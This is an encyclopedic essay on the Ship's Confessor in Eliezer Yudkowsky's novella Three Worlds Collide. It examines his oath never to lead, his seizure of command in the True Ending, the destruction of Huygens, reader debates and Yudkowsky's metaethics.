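# The Confessor in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide"

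## The story and the choice it sets up

The Ship's Confessor is a character in *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality. He is a master of rational thinking who guards the sanity of a starship's leaders and has sworn never to lead. In one of the novella's two endings, he breaks that oath to keep aliens from altering humanity. Readers disagree about whether he was right.

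Yudkowsky published the story in eight parts, one a day, from 30 January to 6 February 2009. It first ran on Overcoming Bias, a blog about self-deception, and is now on LessWrong, a discussion forum that opened later. The science fiction novelist Peter Watts read part of the serial while it was still running and directed his own readers to it. His *In Praise of Baby-Eating* mentions that nothing has blown up yet and describes the story as the sort of first-contact story that Jonathan Swift might have written with a background in game theory.

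Yudkowsky says he wrote "Three Worlds Collide" to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics and rational conduct. Metaethics asks, among other things, what moral words mean. Yudkowsky's naturalistic answer is that "right" refers to what human values pick out, and that no standard outside those values binds every mind. On this view, an alien with other values isn't mistaken about what is right, because it is asking a different question. The Confessor tells the ship's commander in the fourth part that this is true of the aliens they have met, whichever of their words the translation program matches to "should". If he is right about that, moral argument alone can't bring the species to agree, and they are left with bargaining and force.

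*The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the first part, opens in a future where faster-than-light travel works but artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology never did. Ships travel along starlines, wormholes that appear near stars. A science vessel, the *Impossible Possible World*, leaves the colony system Huygens to find out why one starline flared. Its commander, the Lord Administrator Akon, hears advice from a table of officers and then decides alone. The Confessor, robed and hooded in silver, watches them all for signs that they have stopped thinking clearly. At the other end of the starline, the crew find the debris of a nova and an alien ship that has also come to look at it. A third ship, from another alien species, arrives about a day later.

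### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

The first aliens are crystalline creatures whom the crew names Babyeaters. A parent may spawn a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one in a hundred. The children have full-sized brains and can talk. They run away, and they protest while the adults eat them. Death takes about a month, because the brain is hard crystal that keeps working after the rest of the body has dissolved.

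The ship's Xenopsychologist reconstructs how such a species came about. Its ancestors began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. They kept their young in a common pen but could not grow enough food for all of them. Each parent did best by adding more children to the pen, but the tribe did best if all parents culled their young, so tribes punished those who spared their own. Honour and friendship later grew out of the emotions behind this practice, and the Babyeater word for "good" means "to eat children". Once the Babyeaters had the technology to prevent all births but one, they chose not to use it.

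The Babyeaters see humans as monstrous. Their science fiction includes stories in which decent people must exterminate creatures that do not eat their children. The crew of the Babyeater ship instead composes a long argument in verse urging humans to start eating their own children.

The second aliens introduce themselves as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. The Superhappies have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They also feel what others feel, including pain. When the regular crew of their ship learn about the Babyeaters, they become too distressed to function, and three kiritsugu, who assume command in emergencies, take over. The Lady 3rd, the kiritsugu who speaks to Akon, tells him that human existence hurts her people too.

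Yudkowsky gives the two complaints the same structure. Humans acknowledge that adult Babyeaters believe in the winnowing, but they cannot stand that the children don't. The Lady 3rd acknowledges that adult humans have theories about why pain is worth keeping, but she points out that human children know nothing of those theories and only want the pain to stop. Her people will answer any child who calls for that, even if it takes 65,536 ships. Akon has no good reply, and he later wonders why humans only partly numb a broken finger when a ten-year-old is screaming over it.

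Readers debated the parallel in the comments on *The Super Happy People*, the third part. Michael Vassar thought it failed in one direction, because a human can look at the Superhappies and suspect that they live out human values better than humans do, whereas no Babyeater sees humanity that way. Another reader answered that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but rank the duty to winnow above it, much as humans rank self-determination above the removal of a little pain. That reply supports the structure of the parallel but doesn't address the difference in scale. A month of digestion is far worse than a broken finger, so someone could accept the case for rescuing Babyeater children while rejecting the case for removing pain from human children.

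### The pact

The Lady 3rd has the stronger ship and could dictate terms, but in the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, she offers a trade. She proposes to combine the three species' utility functions, their rankings of how good each outcome is, and to compensate each species for what it has to change.

| Species | Gives up or takes on | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Stop eating sentient children; lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two neighbouring civilisations that also breed extra infants and eat most of them |
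| Humans | Lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; eat infants who are not yet sentient | Superhappies who make art and jokes; "untranslatable 2"; an end to the Babyeater children's suffering |
| Superhappies | Seek their pleasure in more complex ways; eat infants who are not yet sentient | Neighbours who no longer suffer; sex with humans, using mechanical aids |

The Babyeaters would go on hunting their young, who would still flee, scream and make simple spoken objections. But the Superhappies would delay the young's self-awareness until after the hunt, so that no one would suffer. Humans and Superhappies would adopt the custom in return. "Untranslatable 2", in the humans' column, is something Superhappies do during sex, apparently a sharing of thoughts, and the Lady 3rd expects it to deepen what humans call love.

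She also expects the Babyeaters to refuse and intends to impose the terms on them, but she hopes that humans will be more reasonable. The Xenopsychologist doubts that humans are free to refuse. The officers estimate that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and the Superhappy ship is growing by 2% an hour, enough to split in two every thirty-five hours. Akon notices how much the Superhappies are offering. His own crew had never thought of compensating the Babyeaters for anything.

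Several readers thought the bargain absurdly one-sided. One argued that fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it if they had been the stronger party, and took their refusal as evidence that it was uneven. The terms support this view, because the Superhappies will complicate their pleasures only as long as the total doesn't fall by much, and neither of the other species gets a similar condition.

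### A weapon that closes the road

While the officers argue, the Ship's Engineer comes in and reports that the constants in Babyeater physics mostly match the human ones, with one exception. The Babyeater figure for the strength of the coupling between starline physics and the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, is ten orders of magnitude larger than the one in human textbooks. He has tested it on the ship's drive, and the Babyeater figure is correct. Human physicists had evidently faked their number and told everyone that measuring it took a generator the size of a small moon, so that nobody would check. They were hiding the fact that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star go supernova.

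An exploding star destroys its starlines, and the Lord Pilot immediately sees how the crew could use this. As far as anyone aboard knows, the human, Babyeater and Superhappy networks connect only through the star where the ships have met, so destroying it would kill the crew but keep the Superhappies out of human space. The officers have begun to accept their own deaths when Akon reminds them that the explosion would also cut both humans and Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying in their parents' stomachs.

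The Lord Pilot has said that the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children every year as they have adults. In *Interlude with the Confessor*, the fourth part, the Confessor tells Akon that the Superhappies will rescue those children whatever humanity does, and that this could outweigh even humanity's extermination. He adds, "Shut up and multiply," Yudkowsky's slogan for following the arithmetic of lives and probabilities even when the answer feels wrong.

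### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Akon thinks about both alien ships in terms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So you get more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The exact numbers don't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines the simplest version by the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S, which here are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

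Yudkowsky had written about the game the year before in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), where he imagined playing against an agent that wants only paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain. You don't care about its payoff, so defecting while it cooperates seems morally as well as selfishly better than mutual cooperation. But two players who both reason this way still do worse than if they had both cooperated. Akon makes nearly the same argument in the second part of the story, when the Lord Pilot wants to destroy the Babyeater ship. The Babyeaters could have fired first and didn't, and Akon refuses to be the one who defects. In the fifth part he applies the same reasoning to the Superhappies, who in his view have cooperated as fairly as they could.

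The story fits the Prisoner's Dilemma only loosely, though. When humans held the upper hand, defection meant destroying the Babyeater ship and reforming the species by force. The Superhappies are about to do that, and one reader complained that the humans were pretending the Superhappies hadn't defected. The timing also differs from the textbook game. The Superhappies have already made their offer, so a human who uses the weapon now does so knowing what they chose. Yudkowsky had said that this corner of the payoff table could seem right.

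### The stunner and the readers' challenge

Akon tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept. She asks whether humanity is allied with the Babyeaters, he says no without thinking, and her ship immediately destroys the Babyeater ship. She says that transforming the Babyeaters will take several weeks and that humanity will be transformed afterwards. Akon orders the ship home. The Lord Pilot screams and lunges. The Confessor, standing unnoticed behind "his target", has drawn his small stunner. Only he may use it aboard the ship, and only when he judges that someone's mind has broken down. The fifth part ends as his arm sweeps out.

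Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the Normal Ending, "Last Tears", the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot and humanity submits to the pact. In the True Ending, "Sacrificial Fire", he stuns Akon, and the crew destroys the star Huygens to cut the aliens off from humanity.

Yudkowsky offered two ways to finish the broken sentence and let readers determine which was the true ending. In the first, the Confessor anaesthetised the Lord Pilot. Yudkowsky left the second blank apart from a note in brackets, which a reader named James Blair later copied out. According to the note, the second would become the True Ending "only if someone suggests it in the comments" before the next part went up the following day. Otherwise the first ending would be the true one. Readers would get the same three remaining parts either way. The idea came from visual novels, a form of interactive fiction in which one storyline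 often has both a normal ending and a true one. The titles of the sixth and seventh parts suggest that someone met the condition.

In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, some readers wanted the Confessor to stun Akon. One of them suspected that the Superhappies had effectively hacked Akon's mind, with speeches fitted to his emotions and live video that gave him no time to think. Another reader suggested threatening to blow up the star unless the Superhappies reformed the Babyeaters and left humans alone. A third would have waited a week for a Superhappy fleet to pass into Babyeater space, then blown up the star. In theory, that would save both the Babyeater children and humanity with the loss of only one ship, but in the Normal Ending a Superhappy vessel follows the *Impossible* home almost at once, so a week was probably too long.

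The reader proposal that matched Yudkowsky's used the layout of the starlines. Blowing up Huygens, at the human end of the route, would cut the Superhappies off from humanity but leave their way to the Babyeaters open. The reader who proposed this was still unsure about choosing it, a decision that depended partly on how many people lived at Huygens.

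## The view that a Confessor must restrain and never rule

The readers who wanted the Confessor to stun Akon were asking him to break the rules of his office, which let him stun a leader whose mind has broken down but not one who is thinking clearly and about to make a terrible decision. The Confessor eventually breaks this rule himself, but before that he argues for it several times and gives its best defence.

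### The office

The Confessor belongs to the Order of Silent Confessors, and his silver robe and hood show that he is on duty. A projection of dark mist inside the hood hides his face, and his voice is slightly altered, so Akon doesn't know who he is outside the robe. Yudkowsky doesn't explain the disguise, but it would make a Confessor hard to bribe or punish.

A Confessor has few formal powers. Besides the stunner, he can put a "Confessor flag" on orders he sends to the prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as public forecasts. A flagged order is posted almost as fast as the signal can travel, and anyone who misuses the flag can lose everything they own. A Confessor may not command or take part in politics. He tells the crew that his duty is to guard "sanity, not morality", and that the Order exists in the hope that a sane humanity will choose what it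 truly desires.

This rationale separates thinking well from wanting the right things. The Confessor points out to the Lady 3rd that Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, is the same everywhere. Someone who applies it better than you do can tell you what your choices will lead to, but that doesn't give him a better claim to decide your goals.

The rule also has a practical reason, which the story leaves unstated. The Confessor alone decides whether a commander has lost his mind. If he could then take command himself, nobody could trust his findings, and no sensible commander would show him any weakness. Akon does show him weakness in the fourth part, when he asks the Confessor in private whether humanity went down the wrong path, a question he feels he could ask nobody else on the ship.

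### How he uses it

When the Lord Pilot first wants to raise deflectors against the Babyeater ship, the Confessor asks whether the aliens have raised any. They haven't, so Akon leaves his own down, reasoning that any species able to colonise space must understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Confessor tells him that he assumes too much, because they are aliens and may not think like humans, but leaves the decision to him. A day later the Pilot calls it madness to leave the ship unprotected. The Confessor replies "in professional tones" that it isn't madness, even though he thinks Akon's reasoning is shaky.

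The Confessor next intervenes physically, when the Master of Fandom, the ship's expert on fiction, begins to say that humans can't impose their standards on the Babyeaters and the Lady Sensory slaps him. The Confessor is too late to stop the blow, but he grabs her arm and tells her that violence "doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood". He doesn't say which of them is right about the Babyeaters. The Xenopsychologist then answers the Master that the children try to escape.

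Soon afterwards the Lord Pilot announces that he will rescue the children and burn down anyone who stands in his way. Akon tries to face him down but can't speak. The Confessor shouts "HOLD", with more force than Akon had ever imagined a single word could have. The Confessor then tells the Pilot that he hasn't said whether his crusade is meant to wipe out the Babyeaters or to keep the survivors under human rule forever, and calls the Pilot's failure to think this through a violation of sanity.

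Some evidence supports the finding. The Pilot was ready to start a war without knowing what he would do if he won it. When the Master had asked what would happen once the rescued children grew up, the Pilot had fallen silent. He then suggested altering the Babyeaters to have one child at a time, and the Xenopsychologist answered that they would grow up loathing themselves.

But the Confessor doesn't rule out the war. When the Master asks whether he would let humanity split over the issue after a proper discussion, he says that objecting would be interfering in politics. He only warns the crew that they may really lose whatever they are willing to trade away. He says they shouldn't wipe out an alien species if they want to avoid genocide, but he lets them decide how much they want to avoid it.

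He also tells everyone to keep discussing the problem and not to propose solutions yet. Yudkowsky had recommended this rule in an earlier essay, "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions" (2007), which draws on Robyn Dawes's account of work by his colleague, the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier noticed that groups start suggesting solutions immediately and that people become attached to their own suggestions, so better ones never come up. He tested the rule by having groups role-play a dispute in which three workers of unequal ability rotate among three jobs and an efficiency expert wants them to stop. Groups without the rule began arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups that had to discuss the problem first more often found a compromise, in which the two abler workers rotate and the third keeps the easiest job. This compromise captured nearly all of the productivity gain.

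The Confessor has to defend the same rule to the Lady 3rd, who asks Akon for his current best plan for the Babyeaters and suspects him of hiding it. The Confessor explains that once humans name a best candidate, they get stuck on it. They are also ashamed to say which of two bad options is better, because saying so feels like endorsing it. The Lady 3rd finds it hard to believe that a species like this can build a spaceship.

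The Confessor gives his quickest warning when the Superhappies first appear on screen as a man so handsome and well dressed that Akon's head swims. He calls out "Superstimulus!", the term for an exaggerated version of something a creature evolved to respond to, which can draw a stronger response than the real thing. The warning clears Akon's head, and Akon still decides what to say to the aliens. The Confessor is just as wary of the opposite mistake, dismissing an argument because of who made it. When Akon wants to mark the Babyeaters' long poem about eating children as spam, the Confessor says somebody should at least read it.

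He does give orders in these scenes, such as "hold" and "sit down." They concern how the crew think and treat each other, so he would say they are part of his job. But he can't restrain people without sometimes helping one side, because an order to keep talking can also affect the outcome. The Pilot's plan depends on surprise, and the Superhappies arrive before the discussion has made any progress. After that, humans no longer have the strongest ship. The Confessor couldn't have known this would happen, and a war begun within a day of first contact would have closed off far more choices.

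### Confessor and kiritsugu

The Lady 3rd rejects the arrangement. When the Confessor explains human psychology to her fluently, she asks whether he is the ship's true decision maker. He says no and cites his oath. She replies that the meeting will settle the future of three species, and that "if you have superior competence, you should assume control." Akon realises he has never thought about it that way.

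Akon then asks whether she is her people's version of a Confessor, and she and the Confessor answer "almost certainly not" at nearly the same moment. The original kiritsugu gave up happiness and suppressed their emotions to become perfectly skilled at helping others. Confessors descend from people who valued truth above all and looked for systematic ways to find it. The two orders use the same laws of reasoning for different purposes. A Confessor would say she commits the ultimate sin by exercising command, while she sees him as someone who refuses to help.

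Her principle is appealing when people share a goal. If a surgeon and a bystander find an injured man, both want him to live, so the surgeon should take over. Superhappies are in much the same position because they share thoughts and feelings directly, so putting the most capable of them in charge probably changes how well they act more than what they are trying to do. The human officers, however, disagree about whether to start a war, and the most skilled thinker among them could take control only by imposing his own answer.

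Even the Superhappies put limits on their kiritsugu. They forced the original ones back to normal life, and the Lady 3rd only inherits their way of thinking and draws on it in an emergency. The caption that introduces her calls her a temporary co-chair. This supports the Confessor's view, since her people seem to have decided that kiritsugu shouldn't hold power permanently. But it also poses a problem for him, because she would say that this is an emergency.

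The name almost certainly alludes to Kiritsugu Emiya, a mercenary in *Fate/Zero*, a prequel to the Japanese visual novel *Fate/stay night*. TV Tropes' *Kiritsugu Emiya* describes him as a man who means well by humanity as a whole and will kill one person to save a hundred. The Master of Fandom mentions *Fate/stay night* alongside *Hamlet*, so Yudkowsky clearly had the series in mind. One reader caught the reference when the Lady 3rd appeared and joked about waiting for her people to use Unlimited Blade Works, a power from the same series. The name suits her order, which set feeling aside to do good, and it suits the Confessor even better once the Master gives it to him as a title.

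Another reader was struck by the idea that rationalism could have distinct branches. He knew that two rational agents could disagree, but he hadn't realised how much they could differ. The story supports the idea if a branch is a group with its own purpose, but not if it is a separate way of reasoning, because both orders rely on the same mathematics.

Neither title seems to have been used much outside the story. The closest counterparts in Yudkowsky's later fiction may be the Keepers of dath ilan, an imaginary civilisation. They also train their thinking far beyond the ordinary, and hold knowledge that could harm other people. The likeness is loose, though, since keeping dangerous secrets is a different job from watching a leader for signs of breakdown.

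### Too old to lead

The Confessor also tells the Lady 3rd that he is too old to lead. One reader wondered whether very old humans might no longer want what younger ones would want on reflection. The explanation in the next part, *Interlude with the Confessor*, is similar. Alone with Akon, the Confessor draws back his hood and shows the face of a man born on Earth about five hundred years earlier, before star travel and the drugs that stop ageing. Fewer than one person in a million is that old.

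Akon suggests that such a man should deal with the aliens, since nobody else aboard has lived through anything comparable. The Confessor refuses absolutely. He says that people his age remember too much disaster and are too cautious to take a bold path. In his view, the young are the world that earlier people suffered to create, and they must decide what to do with it. Many of the ancients became Confessors because pessimism comes easily to them and few people need to be talked into more optimism. "Only youth can Administrate," he says, and he calls this the pact of immortality. Akon counts as young even though he has been an Administrator for a century. The rule makes sense in a society where people no longer die of old age, because without it the first generation could hold power forever.

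As proof, the Confessor tells Akon something the public doesn't know, that the ancients nearly tried to overthrow the government when they still held much of the world's capital. Their descendants had legalised rape, and the ancients thought the future had gone wrong. Akon is amused. He knows the old law as "the Prohibition", can't imagine what harm its repeal could have done, and asks how much money the Confessor lost betting on a catastrophe. The Confessor doesn't give a figure. He says this is why he can never be allowed to make decisions for humankind, and Akon finds that he agrees.

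The chapter's comments came to focus mainly on this passage. One woman wished that Yudkowsky had thought about rape as a means of torture and domination before mentioning it casually in a badly explained line. Another commenter said that the example was bound to make many women so uncomfortable that they would struggle to treat it as a pure hypothetical, and that men who write such thought experiments never seem to choose one that would do the same to men. Others defended the passage as showing a basic human value that has already changed, and said it was meant to horrify readers as the Superhappies' changes should.

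Yudkowsky replied that he imagined a society that had redrawn the boundaries of consent without abolishing them. Its people would still share some things only with those they chose. Kissing someone against their will might be a serious violation among them, more like posting a naked photo of them online than like rape as we know it, with its threat of injury and death. He admitted that none of this was in the story and left readers free to interpret it. He also admitted to a hidden motive related to a different story of his. He said the response was worse than he had hoped but better than he had feared. In a note at the end of the chapter, he wrote that continuing with sex after someone says no is rape in real life, and that he agrees with the law on this.

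His explanation matters to the Confessor's argument because, if the new law did little harm, the ancients nearly overthrew a government over something they had misunderstood, and the Confessor is right to distrust his own horror. But a reader who knows only that rape was legalized may conclude that the ancients were right and should have acted. One critic in a later discussion said that, given unlimited space, he could make anybody's outlandish remark look benign. Another reader noted that many changes that offended earlier generations gave people more rights. Legal rape takes a right away, so it is a poor example of old people being shocked by progress.

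The question came up again when MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, reopened the chapter for discussion. In the only comment there, a reader named Edmund asked Yudkowsky whether he had changed his mind about consent since writing the chapter, and whether it would be better with a longer treatment of the subject or none at all.

The Interlude also contains a better example of the trouble with old memories. Akon is certain that humanity would have rescued the Babyeater children even if the Superhappies had never come. The Confessor thinks people would have been outraged, then counted the cost, then waited for someone else to go first, and then got used to it. He remembers his brother being beaten almost to death while the police barely investigated. Akon replies that this isn't the era the Confessor was born in and that he is wrong about the facts. The story doesn't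 settle who is right, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep the Confessor out of command. His experience may have taught him something permanent about human beings, or only about the ones he grew up with, and he can't tell which by introspection.

### The President of Huygens

The True Ending shows another Confessor, whose case tests whether anyone can keep sanity and morality apart. The crew of the *Impossible* has come home and announced that they will cut the starline to Earth in three hours and forty-one minutes, which will kill everyone still in the Huygens system, where fifteen billion people live. The President has already begun an evacuation, but she says this isn't enough time to get even a tenth of the planet's children out. With eight hours, she could call in ships from Earth and save everyone.

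The President's Confessor tells her that the whole human species is at stake and that any delay makes the aliens more likely to arrive. The President screams at her, asking whether she is being told to shut up and multiply. Then she turns back to the ship's crew and argues that they don't know how close the aliens are, and that nobody has ever tested the weapon, which might produce a flare that burns the planet without destroying the star. When she demands at least nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them, her Confessor stuns her.

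The narrator has no doubts about this. The act was within law and tradition, and "no one could have called that thinking sane." Yet her objections are reasonable ones. Nine hours is five hours and nineteen minutes more than the crew have offered. Suppose the extra wait would save nearly all of the fifteen billion, and let *p* be the chance that it lets the aliens through. Let *N* be the number of humans elsewhere, and let *v* be how bad it is for a person to be altered by the aliens, as a fraction of how bad it is to die. Then waiting is the worse choice roughly when

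*p* × *v* × *N* > 15 billion.

The story doesn't give *N*. If it were 1.5 trillion, *p* × *v* would have to be more than 1%. Someone who thinks alteration is as bad as death should then refuse to wait if the risk is above 1%, while someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should accept any risk up to 10%. A Confessor can correct a leader's estimate of *p*, but *v* is a moral judgment, and the Order has sworn to leave moral judgments alone.

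The President may not have been able to make this calculation properly. The crew told her only that the aliens' values were incompatible with humanity's and let her assume the worst. That makes her willingness to gamble look more reckless, since she had asked whether the aliens meant to wipe out the species and nobody had told her otherwise. She had also been laughing hysterically minutes earlier, and carrying out her threat would have destroyed the only known means of stopping the aliens. So she had arguably broken down. But her Confessor had argued for one side of the decision and then judged her insane when she took the other, which is the conflict of interest that the oath should prevent.

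At least one reader complained that the President was taken out with "very little provocation". Another questioned whether anyone could evacuate a planet in eight hours and suggested eight days. Yudkowsky answered that the Superhappies would be practically certain to show up if it took eight days. That helps justify the crew's hurry in general, but it has little bearing on the five hours that the President wanted.

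Her Confessor's next actions are closer to the Order's ideal. She doesn't take the President's place. She says she will tell the markets that the news made the President unstable, and will recommend that the government continue the evacuation and ask the ship no more questions. The government can still refuse, but her recommendation is plainly about policy, and she makes it just after removing the one official who opposed it. She stays within the law because she has declared the President's mind broken, a claim that the Confessor on the *Impossible* never makes about Akon.

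## The view that the Confessor was right to break his oath

In the True Ending, the Master of Fandom objects that Akon didn't seem insane. The Confessor replies that "Akon was sane," but was also an honest man who would keep his word, "and that I could not allow."

Akon is now unconscious, and the Confessor has ordered the Lord Pilot to take the ship back to Huygens, the Lady Sensory to shut down all communications except one channel, and the Master to get him control of everything the crew own. The Pilot obeys at once and calls him "my lord". The Master protests that a Confessor, of all people, can't seize power. The Confessor answers that he has betrayed his calling three times over and is no longer a Confessor, and he throws back his hood. The Master sees how old he is and tells him he is "twice prohibited" from holding power, presumably as a Confessor and as one of the ancients. The Pilot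 ends the argument by asking whether they are going to save the human species or not. The Master gives in and addresses the Confessor as kiritsugu, a title that makes him flinch.

### The destruction of Huygens

The crew give Huygens its three hours and forty-one minutes of warning by placing a bet. As soon as their ship arrives, they broadcast a new contract to the prediction markets, betting that the starline to Earth will close on time and that everyone still in the system will die within half an hour of its closing. In a note underneath, they tell anyone with a starship to fill it with children and go. The crew stake nearly everything they own on the contract, which gives other traders a reason to take it seriously. Traders with families abandon their positions and rush their children to the starports.

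The Confessor goes on using the authority of his Order even though he has just renounced his office. His bet carries the Confessor flag, and it is illegal because a ship that has made a discovery must publish it before trading on it. When the President of Huygens calls, he puts his hood back on so that he has less to explain, and seats the Pilot in Akon's chair as a figurehead.

The warning is too short to get even a tenth of the planet's children out. While ships leave, the Ship's Engineer uses the drive to bend some of the star's Alderson force, the force behind the starlines, into a loop. The force makes fusion easier, and more fusion produces more of the force, so the process runs away once each round yields more than the last. The Engineer reads out a multiplication factor of 1.05 and then 1.2. Ships are still escaping when the starline fails, and others, delayed by loading one last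 child, are left behind. The blast reaches the crew nine minutes after the star erupts. The Engineer, who came from Huygens, says they have killed fifteen billion people. The true number must be a little lower, since the President gave the same figure before most of the ships had left.

The crew's first plan, to blow up the star where the three species met, would have killed only the crew but abandoned the Babyeater children. Destroying Huygens, at the human end of the route, still lets the Superhappies reach the children.

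| Choice | Humanity | Babyeater children | Humans killed by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the pact | Altered | Superhappies rescue them | None |
| Destroy the star at the meeting place | Unaltered | Nobody can reach them | The crew |
| Destroy Huygens | Unaltered | Superhappies can still rescue them | Up to fifteen billion, including the crew |

A reader asked in the comments why Yudkowsky had considered blowing up Earth before Huygens. Yudkowsky replied that Huygens hadn't occurred to him at first, but that he saw it was the better option as soon as it did. Since most colonies are one jump from Earth, losing the Sun would have fragmented humanity.

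Another reader expected the Superhappies to find a different way into human space soon. Yudkowsky answered that the starline network is unrelated to ordinary distance, so humans would be extremely unlikely to meet the Babyeaters again once Huygens was gone. The same reasoning should apply to the Superhappies. But the nova that brought the species together had sent a flare down every starline out of its system, and another nova could do the same, so the crew may have only delayed another encounter, though for a very long time.

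### The case for refusing

The Confessor never sets out his reasoning in full, but what he says and does suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The pact would destroy things that humans rightly value.
2. No standard outside human values obliges humans to accept it.
3. Akon would keep his word to the Superhappies.
4. Nobody else would stop the pact in time.

Even if all of these claims are true, he should destroy Huygens only if what the pact would destroy is worth more than the lives of the people there.

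Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), posted the day before the story began, gives the best support for thinking the pact a disaster. He argued that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain almost nothing of worth. Human values have many parts, and losing just one can ruin everything. A mind with every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real would feel that it had helped a friend without having helped anyone.

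If pain, embarrassment and heartbreak are as important as boredom, humanity would lose nearly everything under the pact. But Yudkowsky added that "not every single blow" does that much damage, and the loss of pain wasn't among his examples. He preferred a future of sentient beings who have varied and enjoyable experiences, care about more than their own pleasure, and go on learning and choosing freely. The altered humans would probably still fit most of that description, and Akon expects them to keep art, stories and love.

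A better reason to fear the pact is that nobody would want to undo it. Yudkowsky pointed out that when a change destroys a value, no one is left who wants it back. Altered humans wouldn't miss heartbreak, and they would sincerely approve of eating infants. Unaltered humans could still abolish pain later, and the Confessor says they nearly did so once. One reader also worried that a policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values until nothing was left of them. That seems a real danger, because Akon expects that almost any species humans meet will horrify them or be horrified by them. If humanity gives up part of itself at each meeting, the mildness of the first bargain may not matter much.

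Yudkowsky's own remarks on the ending lean toward refusal. When a reader asked why the Superhappies would adopt Babyeater customs after negotiations had failed, he said they were being nice. He explained the premise that they are as nice as aliens can be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values". He noted that some readers had found themselves agreeing with the Superhappies, and wondered how that would turn out in real life. He clearly didn't think their kindness removed the conflict, but he didn't say in that reply that refusing was worth fifteen billion lives.

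### What "right" means

In the *Interlude*, Akon doubts more than the terms of the pact. He fears that humanity went down the wrong path and the Superhappies didn't. The Confessor tells him that the aliens are asking a different question and reminds him that human brains produce an error signal whenever others disagree. He then asks whether Akon would prefer a life free of pain and sorrow, having sex all day long. "Not... really," says Akon. The Confessor replies, "You have judged. What else is there?"

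Yudkowsky had defended this view at length in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He began with a child tied to railway tracks and a switch that stops the train. If the child should live, you should flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, you should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, you should press the button. You should take each action because of what it leads to. But if someone asks why the child should live, there may be no further result to give as a reason.

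Yudkowsky argues that "right" stands for an enormous calculation that human brains carry out but people can't write down. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and control their own lives, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so we can be mistaken about what is right.

He distinguished between two ways of using the word, which look like this as functions:

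- right(person, act) depends on the values of whichever person you put in.
- right(act) uses one fixed set of values, the ones the speaker already means by "right".

Yudkowsky used the second. Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Then right(you, killing) changes, because your values have changed, but right(killing) doesn't. If you then killed people, it would still be wrong. The Superhappies' treatment is like this pill. Humans who underwent it would be glad of the change, but that wouldn't show that people should agree to it beforehand.

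He made a related point in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a parable about a species that lives to build correct heaps of pebbles but can't say what makes a heap correct. They accept a heap of 13 but find a heap of 8 absurd. A great leader once built heaps of 91, which later generations scattered. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher ended it by placing a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. So there are facts about which Pebblesorters are right, and they do make progress. But understanding this gives a human no reason to pile up pebbles. The Pebblesorters' mistake is to assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind, including the artificial ones they plan to build, would want the same heaps.

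The parable supports the Confessor by showing how the Superhappies could be much cleverer than humans without having any authority over human values. But it also suggests how they might be worth listening to. An outsider who was good at arithmetic could have told the Pebblesorters that 1,957 was a mistake by their own standard. The Lady 3rd may be doing something similar when she points out that human children just want their pain to stop. If that argument would persuade humans on reflection, then it counts by human standards, whoever makes it. The Confessor caricatured her offer when he asked about having sex all day, so Akon's reluctant answer doesn't settle much.

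In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, a reader named Allan called the theory another kind of relativism. He accepted that an act could be objectively right according to "Morality_8472", but asked why we should choose that morality over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky replied that Allan had just used the word "should", and asked what it meant if it didn't already refer to some morality. This is a good reply to someone who wants to choose values without having any, but it helps less when two people disagree. Another reader objected that different people's calculations might differ, and Yudkowsky later added a passage arguing that human brains are similar enough for us to hope for agreement. But the Lord Pilot would rather die than let the Superhappies change humanity, and Akon is inclined to accept. One of them may have misjudged a shared standard, or their standards may differ, and we can't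 tell which from the theory alone.

The theory removes one reason for yielding, the fear that a more advanced species has discovered a moral truth that binds everyone, but it doesn't show that refusing is worth the deaths. The first question in Yudkowsky's own sketch of the human calculation is whether everyone survived. He also wrote that his theory leaves people with the moral arguments they were already having, which in this case would be about Huygens.

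### Akon's word and the time left

Akon didn't promise much. He told the Lady 3rd that he was inclined to accept but couldn't speak for all humankind. Still, his refusal to defect against either alien species makes it believable that he would feel bound by his word, though one reader asked why he would in such circumstances.

The Confessor can't know how Akon would have reacted to the Huygens plan. Akon rejected the first supernova plan because it abandoned the Babyeater children, and destroying Huygens answers that objection. Nobody suggested it to him before he gave the Lady 3rd his answer. A Confessor may give advice, so if this one had thought of the plan a few minutes earlier, he could have suggested it without breaking his oath. Once Akon had answered her, Akon's honesty was an obstacle to the plan.

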